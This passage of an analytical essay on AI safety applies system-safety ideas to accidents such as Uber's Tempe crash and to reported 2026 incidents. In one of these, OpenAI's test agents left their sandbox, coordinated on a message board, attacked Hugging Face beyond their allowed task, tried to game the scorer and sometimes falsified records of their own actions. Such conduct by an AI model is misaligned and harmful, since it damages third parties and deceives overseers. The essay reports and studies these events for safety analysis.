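Macrae cites the 2016 agenda under the technological domain, treating it as part of the explanation for accidents rather than as a mistake. He also describes how the domains affect one another. In November 2017, according to press reports, Uber set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. A few days later it removed the software's ability to brake in some emergencies, to reduce sudden stops. The two-way test shows that better braking would have helped, but we need an account like Macrae's to explain why the company chose worse braking.

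Macrae's evidence about Uber's culture is limited, since much of it comes from journalists' interviews with current and former staff, and he calls his framework provisional. Its domains also overlap. The one-second delay before braking, for example, appears under the structural, organisational and technological headings. Counting patterns therefore cannot show which domain matters most, and four of the five domains are non-technological because he divided the material that way.

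A framework built from one accident is bound to fit that accident, so it has to be tested on others. None of the 24 patterns describes a machine that works against the controls on it, and Uber's software, though faulty, did not act to evade its operator.

### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out through a service that many of them shared.

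OpenAI published a technical report on the breach on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI let them study what the agents did and why. The agreed scope excluded the safeguards, the company's response, and how the behaviour arose in training. Outsiders have therefore examined the evidence about the agents, but most of the evidence about the organisation comes from OpenAI itself.

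Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in the target program. In their reasoning, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined to help the group find a way to cheat. The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in places, apparently in small trials.

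The two reports disagree about why hundreds of agents attacked another company. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the codes that would have counted as success, but hesitated to submit them because they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained them. On this account, the attack was meant to get around a check that OpenAI was not running.

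Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence on motive, because they worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could not read that much text themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but write that they might have missed some.

### What OpenAI did before the breach

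OpenAI gives a timeline that includes several points at which people could have intervened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test but advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
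| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach, four days after Hugging Face made it public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the breach as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. In early July, incident-response leaders did not know how significant the message board was, although some of their colleagues had seen it. A similar gap in knowledge preceded the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Macrae's epistemic domain covers this kind of failure well, since one of its patterns is an organisation that runs more tests than it can learn from.

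The tasks were another fault in the agents' surroundings. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of these tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, but OpenAI considers impossible tasks a significant reason agents began to probe their surroundings.

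Training is harder to assign to either the model or the organisation, because faults in the training setup produced a fault in the model, and the model then got past the controls around it. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that cheating and forbidden probing had both increased as training went on. Some training tasks had technical faults that left no permitted solution, and agents that broke the rules to complete them received reward. The main model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available.

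This is reward hacking, a problem on the 2016 list, but the list does not cover the organisational history behind it. OpenAI says that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. It could train on fewer tasks and check them better, though this would be slower. A system-safety analyst would treat the decision about how many tasks to use and how well to check them as part of the accident.

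### The two-way test applied to the breach

Changing the model is the harder half of the test to assess. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't show which model was more likely to attack, because that also depends on how many runs each model had in total. If the research model accounted for 95% of all runs, the two models were equally likely to attack. Wijk and colleagues could not publish some of the numbers needed to compare their rates.

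GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the breach suggests that replacing one model with the other might not have prevented it. But one agent refused to take part, so a better-behaved model is at least conceivable. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes that agent's reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious. The attack would not have happened if all the agents had behaved this way, but it is unknown whether OpenAI could have trained such a model by July.

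The evidence is mixed on whether changing the models' surroundings prevents accidents. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and blocked the routes it knew about, but agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild. This supports the agent-centred worry that a capable agent will find the next gap. But the repairs were narrow. Stopping the tests on 27 June, or keeping them stopped after 5 July, would have prevented this breach, whatever the models were inclined to do.

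A later experiment supports the critics more directly. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, and the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. In a separate trial, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it was testing its own products.

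Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk, because seven of the 700 attackers would remain, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's systems, which others then copied. It also matters how the reduction came about. Instructions are part of the model's surroundings, but they work only if the model follows them, and these agents had already ignored one about which flaw to use. A reviewer that can block an action does not depend on the agent's cooperation in the same way.

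The breach supports both sides, because it required agents that were ready to leave their task and a company that kept running them after several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions both the reduced safeguards and the models' misaligned actions, and CyberScoop reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

The critics have the better case about what to change first, because people can decide to stop a test, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably stays within its task. However, the breach casts doubt on whether controls can be trusted under any approach that treats the model as a passive part. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls and adds that agents may attack the controls themselves. An agent that gains control of a shared service can defeat several controls at once, much as one design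 error shut down both computers on the Ariane 5.

In response, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, and it later told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could not query it. This sensible precaution has made the test harder to complete, because for now nobody can run the same model in safer surroundings to see how much of the behaviour disappears.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

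OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which one of the company's Claude models reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online, and six of them (about one in 23,500) were affected.

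News reports differed on what went wrong. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, which puts the focus on the models' conduct. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) used Anthropic's phrase "configuration error" for a mistake, made by the people who set up the test, that had left the models with internet access. If Anthropic's account is right, the models did not have to get past a barrier to go online.

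The models also attacked because the testers had asked them to. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Their objective was roughly the one the testers intended, but their picture of their surroundings was wrong, and Leveson's process model describes that error better than a fault in the objective does.

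Closing the connection would have prevented all three incidents, whichever model was running. A different model might also have prevented some of the harm by stopping once there was evidence that the targets were real. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently at that point. But each model was working in a different scenario, which may explain the difference. A fair comparison would put all three models in the same scenario.

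Anthropic's monitoring was also at fault. The earliest incident dates from April, but the company didn't find it until it went looking in July, although the records had been available all along. It then identified all three incidents within about a day. Responsibility was also divided, because the tests involved an outside partner's environment. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is reasonable when two organisations could each have relied on the other.

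The Anthropic incidents therefore support the system-safety side more strongly than the Hugging Face breach does. The agent-centred side can still argue, more narrowly, that it matters what a model does once it has reason to think it was misinformed about its surroundings.

### Who gets to investigate

Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Both incidents became public through the companies' own reviews, and companies that have not done similar reviews may have such incidents in their records. The two cases cannot show how often either kind of fault causes harm.

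Investigators could learn more from each case if they had wider access. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) contrasts two responses to AI failures. In the film *Blade Runner*, specialists secretly hunt down and destroy deviant machines. Air crash investigators, known as "tin kickers", examine the whole system, involve everyone concerned, and publish what they learn without assigning blame. OpenAI's response had elements of both, since it withdrew the model but also rebuilt the environment and published a long account of its mistakes.

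AI lacks an investigator who can examine both the model and the organisation around it. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB studied the car's software as well as Uber's staffing and supervision, and it did not depend on Uber to define its scope. In the investigation at OpenAI, the company agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the text, although Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI was forthcoming. The Decoder reports that METR has called for deeper investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

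Without such access, the evidence will tend to support whichever explanation the outsiders were allowed to study. Here they studied the agents, and the best-documented facts are about what the agents did. OpenAI still has not explained why it let the test continue on 27 June, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

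## Can a general-purpose model be made safe without a defined use?

A hazard analysis starts from a list of losses, and an analyst can write that list only for a particular use. At Bhopal the use was storing a toxic chemical near a city, and in the Dutch benefits office it was checking families' claims. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has no single defined use. Its developer builds it for many uses and customers choose among them, so the same model may write advertisements for one company and advise nurses for another. System-safety critics conclude that nobody can call such a model safe in itself. Many AI safety researchers reply that some facts about a model matter wherever people use it.

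### Dobbe's reply to the International AI Safety Report

In January 2025, 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full International AI Safety Report, which reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI and technical ways to reduce them. A week later, just before an AI summit in Paris, Dobbe published a reply, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

Dobbe found some common ground with the report, which recommends system safety and defines it broadly enough to include organisational structures and human factors. But the recommendation is missing from the executive summary, and the glossary defines a system as one or more models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters, without including people. It defines safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that these definitions hide remedies such as work protocols, training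 requirements for staff, and bans.

He also accuses the report of mistaking reliability for safety, the error that the first of Leveson's seven lessons warns against. He gives two sound examples, an accurate face-recognition system used maliciously and aviation's safe use of imperfect weather forecasts, but the accusation is not quite right. The report's glossary counts giving users dangerous information as unsafe, and a model that reliably obeyed its users would give them such information. The report judges safety by a model's outputs, which is a narrow view but a different mistake from equating safety with reliability.

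Dobbe's next objection concerns responsibility. The report warns that malfunctions can cause serious harm even when users intend none. Dobbe replies that ordinary users cannot be expected to spot a malfunction, whereas a developer who knows that a model is biased or unreliable can foresee the harm. Calling the harm "unintended" may therefore shift responsibility onto users, who become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they could hardly control. This argument is persuasive for general faults. But a developer who can foresee that some answers will be wrong perhaps cannot foresee that a clinic will copy one into a patient's record. The company that sold the clinic its software is better placed to foresee that, so the relevant knowledge is often split between two companies.

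Dobbe's deepest objection is that generative AI is the "epitome" of what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has almost no physical limits like those the strength of steel places on a bridge builder, so it grows until people can no longer understand it. When a fault appears, competition and cost encourage a company to add another layer of software instead of redesigning the system. Dobbe argues that AI companies do something similar when they take a trained model as given and add filters or further training based on human feedback.

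His evidence is that researchers cannot explain the internal workings of large models. But the passage he quotes from Leveson is about people who do not understand what the software should or should not do. These are different problems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it worked, but they knew what it was for. A general-purpose model has both problems, and choosing a use solves only the lack of a purpose.

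### How far the "oxymoron" argument goes

Dobbe concludes, in a section heading, that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. His argument has four steps:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings.
2. Engineers can derive the safety requirements for a component only from those of the system.
3. A general-purpose model belongs to no particular system.
4. Therefore nobody can call the model itself safe.

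The conclusion follows if one accepts Leveson's definition of safety, but it is weaker than the word "oxymoron" suggests. By the same reasoning, the model itself cannot be called unsafe either, and systems containing it are not necessarily dangerous. Engineers make safe buildings out of standard steel beams, even though a beam is neither safe nor unsafe before it is part of a building.

Dobbe is more careful in his text than in his heading. He answers the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe with "In some ways, yes," but accepts that people may be able to work with unsafe outputs if the rest of the system stops those outputs from causing harm. He recommends simpler, purpose-built models for many, but not all, safety-critical settings. He therefore establishes that developers and their customers must demonstrate safety for each use separately.

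Dobbe also makes an empirical argument, which is harder to dismiss. He writes that more general systems enter more complex settings, and that this complexity creates further hazards. The comparison with the beam supports him, because an engineer can use a beam's rated load to calculate whether a floor will hold. A general-purpose model has no such rating, and good results on one task guarantee little about the next. Demonstrating that it is safe for a demanding use might therefore cost more than building a simpler model. That will vary by case, and Dobbe makes his recommendation without comparing the two options in any particular setting.

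### An operating envelope for each use

Two years earlier, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, had proposed assessing risk one use at a time. She borrowed the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf argues that without such a description, a general model has so many possible applications that its risks are "intractable" to assess. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

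Khlaaf's description of a domain has five headings: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the organisation's assets. The analyst has to consider every heading, even where no risk is apparent, and then rate each hazard by probability and severity. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application, from journalism to defence, and wants a separate assessment for each intended use. A model sold for all 17 fields would need at least 17 assessments, and in practice many more, because a single field such as "human health" covers both appointment reminders and insulin doses.

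Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment. In her view, making a system do what people want is a design requirement, while safety concerns the harm a system may do even when it meets its requirements. The Dutch risk model illustrates the difference because it could do harm even when it found errors as intended.

She admits one serious difficulty, which is that nobody can yet estimate how often a large model will fail, as engineers can for a control circuit. This makes it hard to say how much risk is tolerable. Limits on use are also hard to enforce, because an open chat window accepts any question, whereas a manufacturer can prevent a car from driving itself outside a mapped area. A list of approved uses may have no more effect than Amazon's advice to police about Rekognition's threshold, which customers were free to ignore. The proposal therefore suits a finished product, such as a hospital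 tool that accepts only certain inputs, better than the model inside it.

### What a test can show before anyone chooses a use

The opposing case starts from abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, its developer can rule out that danger without listing the model's customers. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this kind of argument "total inability to cause a catastrophe". It is one of four kinds that they say a developer could offer in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

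A simple calculation shows what each side gets right:

expected losses = outputs × share that are dangerous × share of those that lead to a loss.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions about medicine doses and 2% of its answers, or 200, are dangerously wrong. In a hospital where a pharmacist checks the answers and catches 95% of these errors, ten reach patients, while in one where a hurried nurse catches only half, 100 do. The critics are right that the model's error rate can't be used to distinguish these hospitals. But halving that rate would halve the number of errors that reach patients in both, as long as the staff kept checking just as carefully. If a model never produces a certain kind of dangerous output, no patient in any hospital is harmed by it.

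If tests of a model alone show that it lacks an ability, they rule out the harms that depend on that ability, whatever the model is used for. Finding that the model has the ability does not settle whether any harm will follow. Such tests can therefore support some claims about safety, which refutes Dobbe's broadest statement, that nobody can make any without a context.

However, the argument from inability applies only in some cases. Most of the harms that fairness researchers study require no rare ability, since a plausible wrong answer is enough to mislead a nurse. Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model can also gain abilities from its surroundings. In the Hugging Face breach, one agent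 found a way in and others copied it, so testing a single agent in isolation would have understated what the group could do. Finally, the argument fails once a model acquires the ability in question.

### Testing in three layers

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) tried to combine the two positions in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They worked at Google DeepMind, which builds general-purpose models, and adopted Leveson's principle that context determines whether a capability causes harm. They call capability testing "critical, but insufficient" and add two layers of evaluation.

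| Layer | What researchers study | Example: false information |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data and its filters | How often does it state falsehoods? |
| Human interaction | People using a particular application | Do users believe the falsehoods? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Does trust in shared media decline? |

Researchers can work on all three layers at once, and a finding in one may suggest what to look for in another. For example, if a product works worse for some groups of users, its wider use may increase inequality.

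Weidinger and colleagues then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were in the capability layer, and studies of human interaction or systemic impact were rare. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video. Coverage of each kind of harm was also uneven. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 14 dealt with bias about gender and occupation, and the researchers found little on traits such as religion, disability or social class.

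The survey collects what one group knows, so it may have gaps, and the number of tests in a layer does not measure their quality. But the imbalance does not seem to be limited to this survey. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that other reviews also found that most safety evaluations test single responses to prompts written by researchers. Tests of longer conversations remained scarce, and those that existed usually assumed a malicious user.

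The three layers include model tests as one part of a safety evaluation. They still require a defined use, because researchers studying human interaction have to choose a product, its users and their purpose. The layers also measure harm without making anyone responsible for preventing it, as a safety constraint would.

### A hazard analysis with and without a defined use

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tested whether STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, worked for different kinds of AI. They applied it to three systems, only one of which was general-purpose.

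| | Sepsis alert | Insulin dosing | Storyboarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Linear model that predicts infection in premature babies | Learning algorithm for an artificial pancreas | Text-to-image models that artists use to plan videos |
| Who acts | A doctor, after a warning | The software | The artist |
| Possible losses | Life, time, privacy, a doctor's reputation | Life, comfort and autonomy, efficiency, money | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation |
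| Main sources | A meeting with the developers and a published paper | Eight months of meetings with two researchers | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

STPA's steps worked for all three systems, with some changes. The analysts found unsafe actions that came from malfunctions (a pump that delivers too little insulin), from poor design or misuse (an image filter with the wrong threshold), and from poor coordination (developers who receive incomplete safety requirements). They also found that retraining, updates or wider use can change what a system does faster than its safeguards change, a source of loss they consider particular to AI.

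The safety of even a simple model, such as the sepsis alert, depends on where and how people use it. The alert normally advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to follow it, it in effect controls their decisions. A test of the model alone might show acceptable accuracy without revealing that doctors trust the alert too much or misunderstand its warnings.

For the text-to-image models, the analysts had trouble deciding where the system ended. They judged that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making and publishing one specific output, a storyboard. They could then identify the controls on harmful content: the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. This supports Khlaaf, because the general-purpose system became analysable once somebody had chosen a use.

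The same case also qualifies her argument. The analysts drew two more boundaries, around data collection and model development, both of which happen before customers choose their uses. In one of their scenarios, a launch deadline leaves a specialist too little time to review the dataset. A developer can correct that once for every later customer. System safety can therefore begin before the final use is known, provided there is a definite activity with identifiable people in charge, such as building a model.

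This is evidence that the method can be applied, but it does not show that the method prevents harm. One author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. *From Silos to Systems* does not test whether another method would have found the same hazards. The storyboarding case is also mild, since its listed losses include no death or injury. None of the three systems was an agent of the kind that attacked Hugging Face.

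### Safety cases for training

Training a model is also a definite activity. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

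The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, in training the model, developers should remove faulty tasks and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Other guidelines concern the systems around the model. Developers should use versions of the model from the training run to attack its containment, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. A serious alert should call a member of staff and automatically pause the run.

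Much of this is system safety, although it isn't called that. A training run has a known location, staff and set of connections, so an analyst can list its losses and constraints without guessing what customers will do. The automatic pause is an enforced constraint, whereas before the Hugging Face breach an alert had left the decision to staff. The critics' objection to an undefined use has little force here. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company.

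OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, goes further by describing a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

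A model's context includes what it can access. A model cut off from the internet and the same model running on an employee's computer are different systems in Leveson's sense, and OpenAI now assesses them separately. This approach suits harm that an agent does by itself, but it is less suited to harm that comes from people's reliance on a model, because an assistant can mislead a nurse about a dose without having access to anything.

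The wider literature on safety cases has a similar gap. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) likewise refers to "a given operational context". Yet in the 2024 paper, the developers who are expected to explain why their systems are safe enough do not include the companies that build products on top of them, though those companies often know most about the context. Regulation also tends to start with the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to "frontier models" under a Californian law and to general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

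The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which lists Rismani among its authors, recommends using several layers of protection. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* names threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting among the practices the report highlights. Incident reporting fits Leveson's approach well because it gives an organisation feedback about what happens in use. Capability evaluations still assess only the model. Khlaaf had criticised the use of threat modelling for safety because it is designed to protect a system from its surroundings rather than to protect the surroundings from the system, but she accepted it as one part of a wider safety assessment.

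These measures address the critics' concerns for the part of a model's life that its developer controls. They extend the analysis from the model to the sandboxes, monitors and staff around it, but only partly to its uses. A hospital that buys an assistant needs the developer's evidence about what the model can do and how often it fails, much as a builder needs a beam's rated load. Somebody must then show that the hospital's own staff and procedures will catch the remaining errors, but OpenAI's training guidelines do not assign this task to anyone.

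## Who decides what counts as safe?

Somebody has to decide which losses a hospital's procedures must prevent before the hospital can show that those procedures make an AI assistant safe. Leveson defines safety by the losses stakeholders consider unacceptable, which leaves open who the stakeholders are and whose losses come first. In 2023 this became a public dispute between people who feared losing control of future AI and people who studied the harm existing systems were already doing.

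### The statements of 2023

The dispute began in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on existential risk. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, and whether they should let machines spread propaganda and take over every job. They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

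The letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper about large language models, as part of its evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors objected within days in DAIR (2023), a reply on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and agreed that technology executives should not decide alone. But they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the software can do and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They wanted a say for the people most affected, including migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs, and artists whose work companies had taken. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Reuters that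 ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Their reply also claims that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms, which is too strong. The harms they list include the spread of synthetic media, and the letter asks about machine-made propaganda. The letter also calls for independent audits and for liability when AI causes harm, both of which fairness and accountability researchers had wanted for years.

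On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the last of whom, Dario Amodei, was first author of the 2016 agenda. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a short preamble, which says that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Like their critics, the statement's supporters seem to have believed that the other side was getting the attention.

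FAccT's executive committee and members answered in June, during the annual conference, with a statement that their research had long anticipated harm from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability" and showed how to "design, audit, or resist" such systems. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported over 150 signatories at the launch, and the list later passed 250. Dobbe and Raji signed, as did four of the five researchers who wrote "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems". David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Roman Yampolskiy, who all work on AI safety, also signed, so the two camps were less separate than headlines made them seem.

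*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science* in July, came closest to Dobbe's argument. Seth Lazar, a philosopher on FAccT's executive committee, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, observed that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current harm. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. Lazar and Nelson called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

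### Exposure, scale and irreversibility

There are two good reasons to let the people exposed to a harm define it. First, they often know things that developers do not. A Dutch family whose letters the benefits office had lost could have told officials how a "check" might harm them. Second, they bear the losses from risks that someone else chose to take, and a company that defines safety for them can leave out harms that would be expensive to prevent.

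The opposing argument is about scale. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people, the expected toll is eight million deaths, far more than the harm in any case the critics have studied. But if the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll falls to 800. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth, so the result mostly depends on each side's prior beliefs.

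Irreversibility is a better reason because it does not depend on a precise probability. After the Mars Polar Lander crashed, engineers added one line of code to the next lander. No one could make such a fix after an extinction, so any precaution has to come before there is direct evidence that it is needed. Hendrycks made a milder version of this argument when he pointed out that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. In the same statement, he said the world also had to deal with immediate risks.

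Where the next pound of funding should go depends on what it would achieve, not only on the size of the possible loss. Someone could consider extinction the worst possible outcome and still fund inspectors of welfare software, if inspectors reliably prevent harm and nobody knows how to spend the same sum usefully on reducing the risk of extinction.

The critics' principle that people exposed to a harm should have a say about it does not always favour a focus on present harms. Everyone is exposed to extinction, so by this principle everyone should have a say about it, including the migrants and workers on whose behalf the critics spoke. The Center for AI Safety cites a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll shows that the worry extends beyond executives and philosophers, but it does not show how people would rank that threat against losing a job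 or a benefit.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the term "distraction argument" for the claim that speculative risks take money, talent and attention from present ones. They pair it with engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" are often too vague to build into a system. The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, and there is little evidence for it. Companies cut trust-and-safety teams while investing in AI safety, but they might have cut them anyway to save money.

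The Future of Life Institute's later record is also some evidence against the idea that attention is in fixed supply. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice on both present harms and emerging threats, and in March 2026 it published a declaration against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Gebru and her colleagues had accused the institute of ignoring three harms, including the concentration of power. However, a declaration takes few resources and doesn't show how the institute divides its budget.

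### A dispute over a word

Governments were now funding "AI safety", so it mattered what the term covered. In November 2023, at the time of the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Some critics were still wary. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that many had applauded Harris for mentioning current harms, but that her speech still tied policy firmly to "safe AI".

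Others thought the term "AI safety" had grown too broad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making bank loans fair. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Yudkowsky suspected bias researchers of broadening the term to weaken work on preventing extinction. Nelson replied that academics and company safety teams had always used it broadly, and that the British government had narrowed it. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) partly supports her, tracing the broad meaning in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to conventional safety science.

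Albergotti sides with Yudkowsky, and compares a broadly defined "AI safety" to a workplace safety regulator that also had to prevent discrimination and retrain the unemployed. This is a sensible objection to giving every problem to one agency, but a weaker one to using one word for them all, because safety engineers already list different losses separately and assign each constraint to whoever can enforce it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues similarly, from philosophy, that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between them.

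### Two arguments that do not need each other

The critics usually combined a political argument about who chooses and ranks the losses to prevent with an engineering argument for looking beyond the model to prevent the chosen losses. But nothing in system safety gives present harm priority over future harm. Engineers who use Leveson's methods analyse accidents that have not happened yet, and they could rank extinction first among the losses to prevent.

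Hendrycks shows that a person can accept much of the engineering without the politics. He drew on Leveson in his 2022 guide for researchers, and a year later his organisation published the statement on extinction. Gebru and her co-authors did the reverse, demanding a say for affected people without using hazard analysis. Someone could also share that demand while believing that better training is the best way to meet it. A weakness in one argument therefore does not undermine the other. Developers will still need constraints around their models even if fears of extinction prove exaggerated, and the public will still have a claim to decide which risks companies may take even if those fears prove justified.

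### What safety researchers publish

Both sides in 2023 tended to speak as if AI safety research were mainly about extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this against the published literature. They searched two large databases, closing the search on 1 November 2023, and found 2,666 papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords combined a term for AI with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found another 117 by following references from 11 influential works, including the 2016 agenda. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading the full texts, they kept 383 papers, about one in seven, and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

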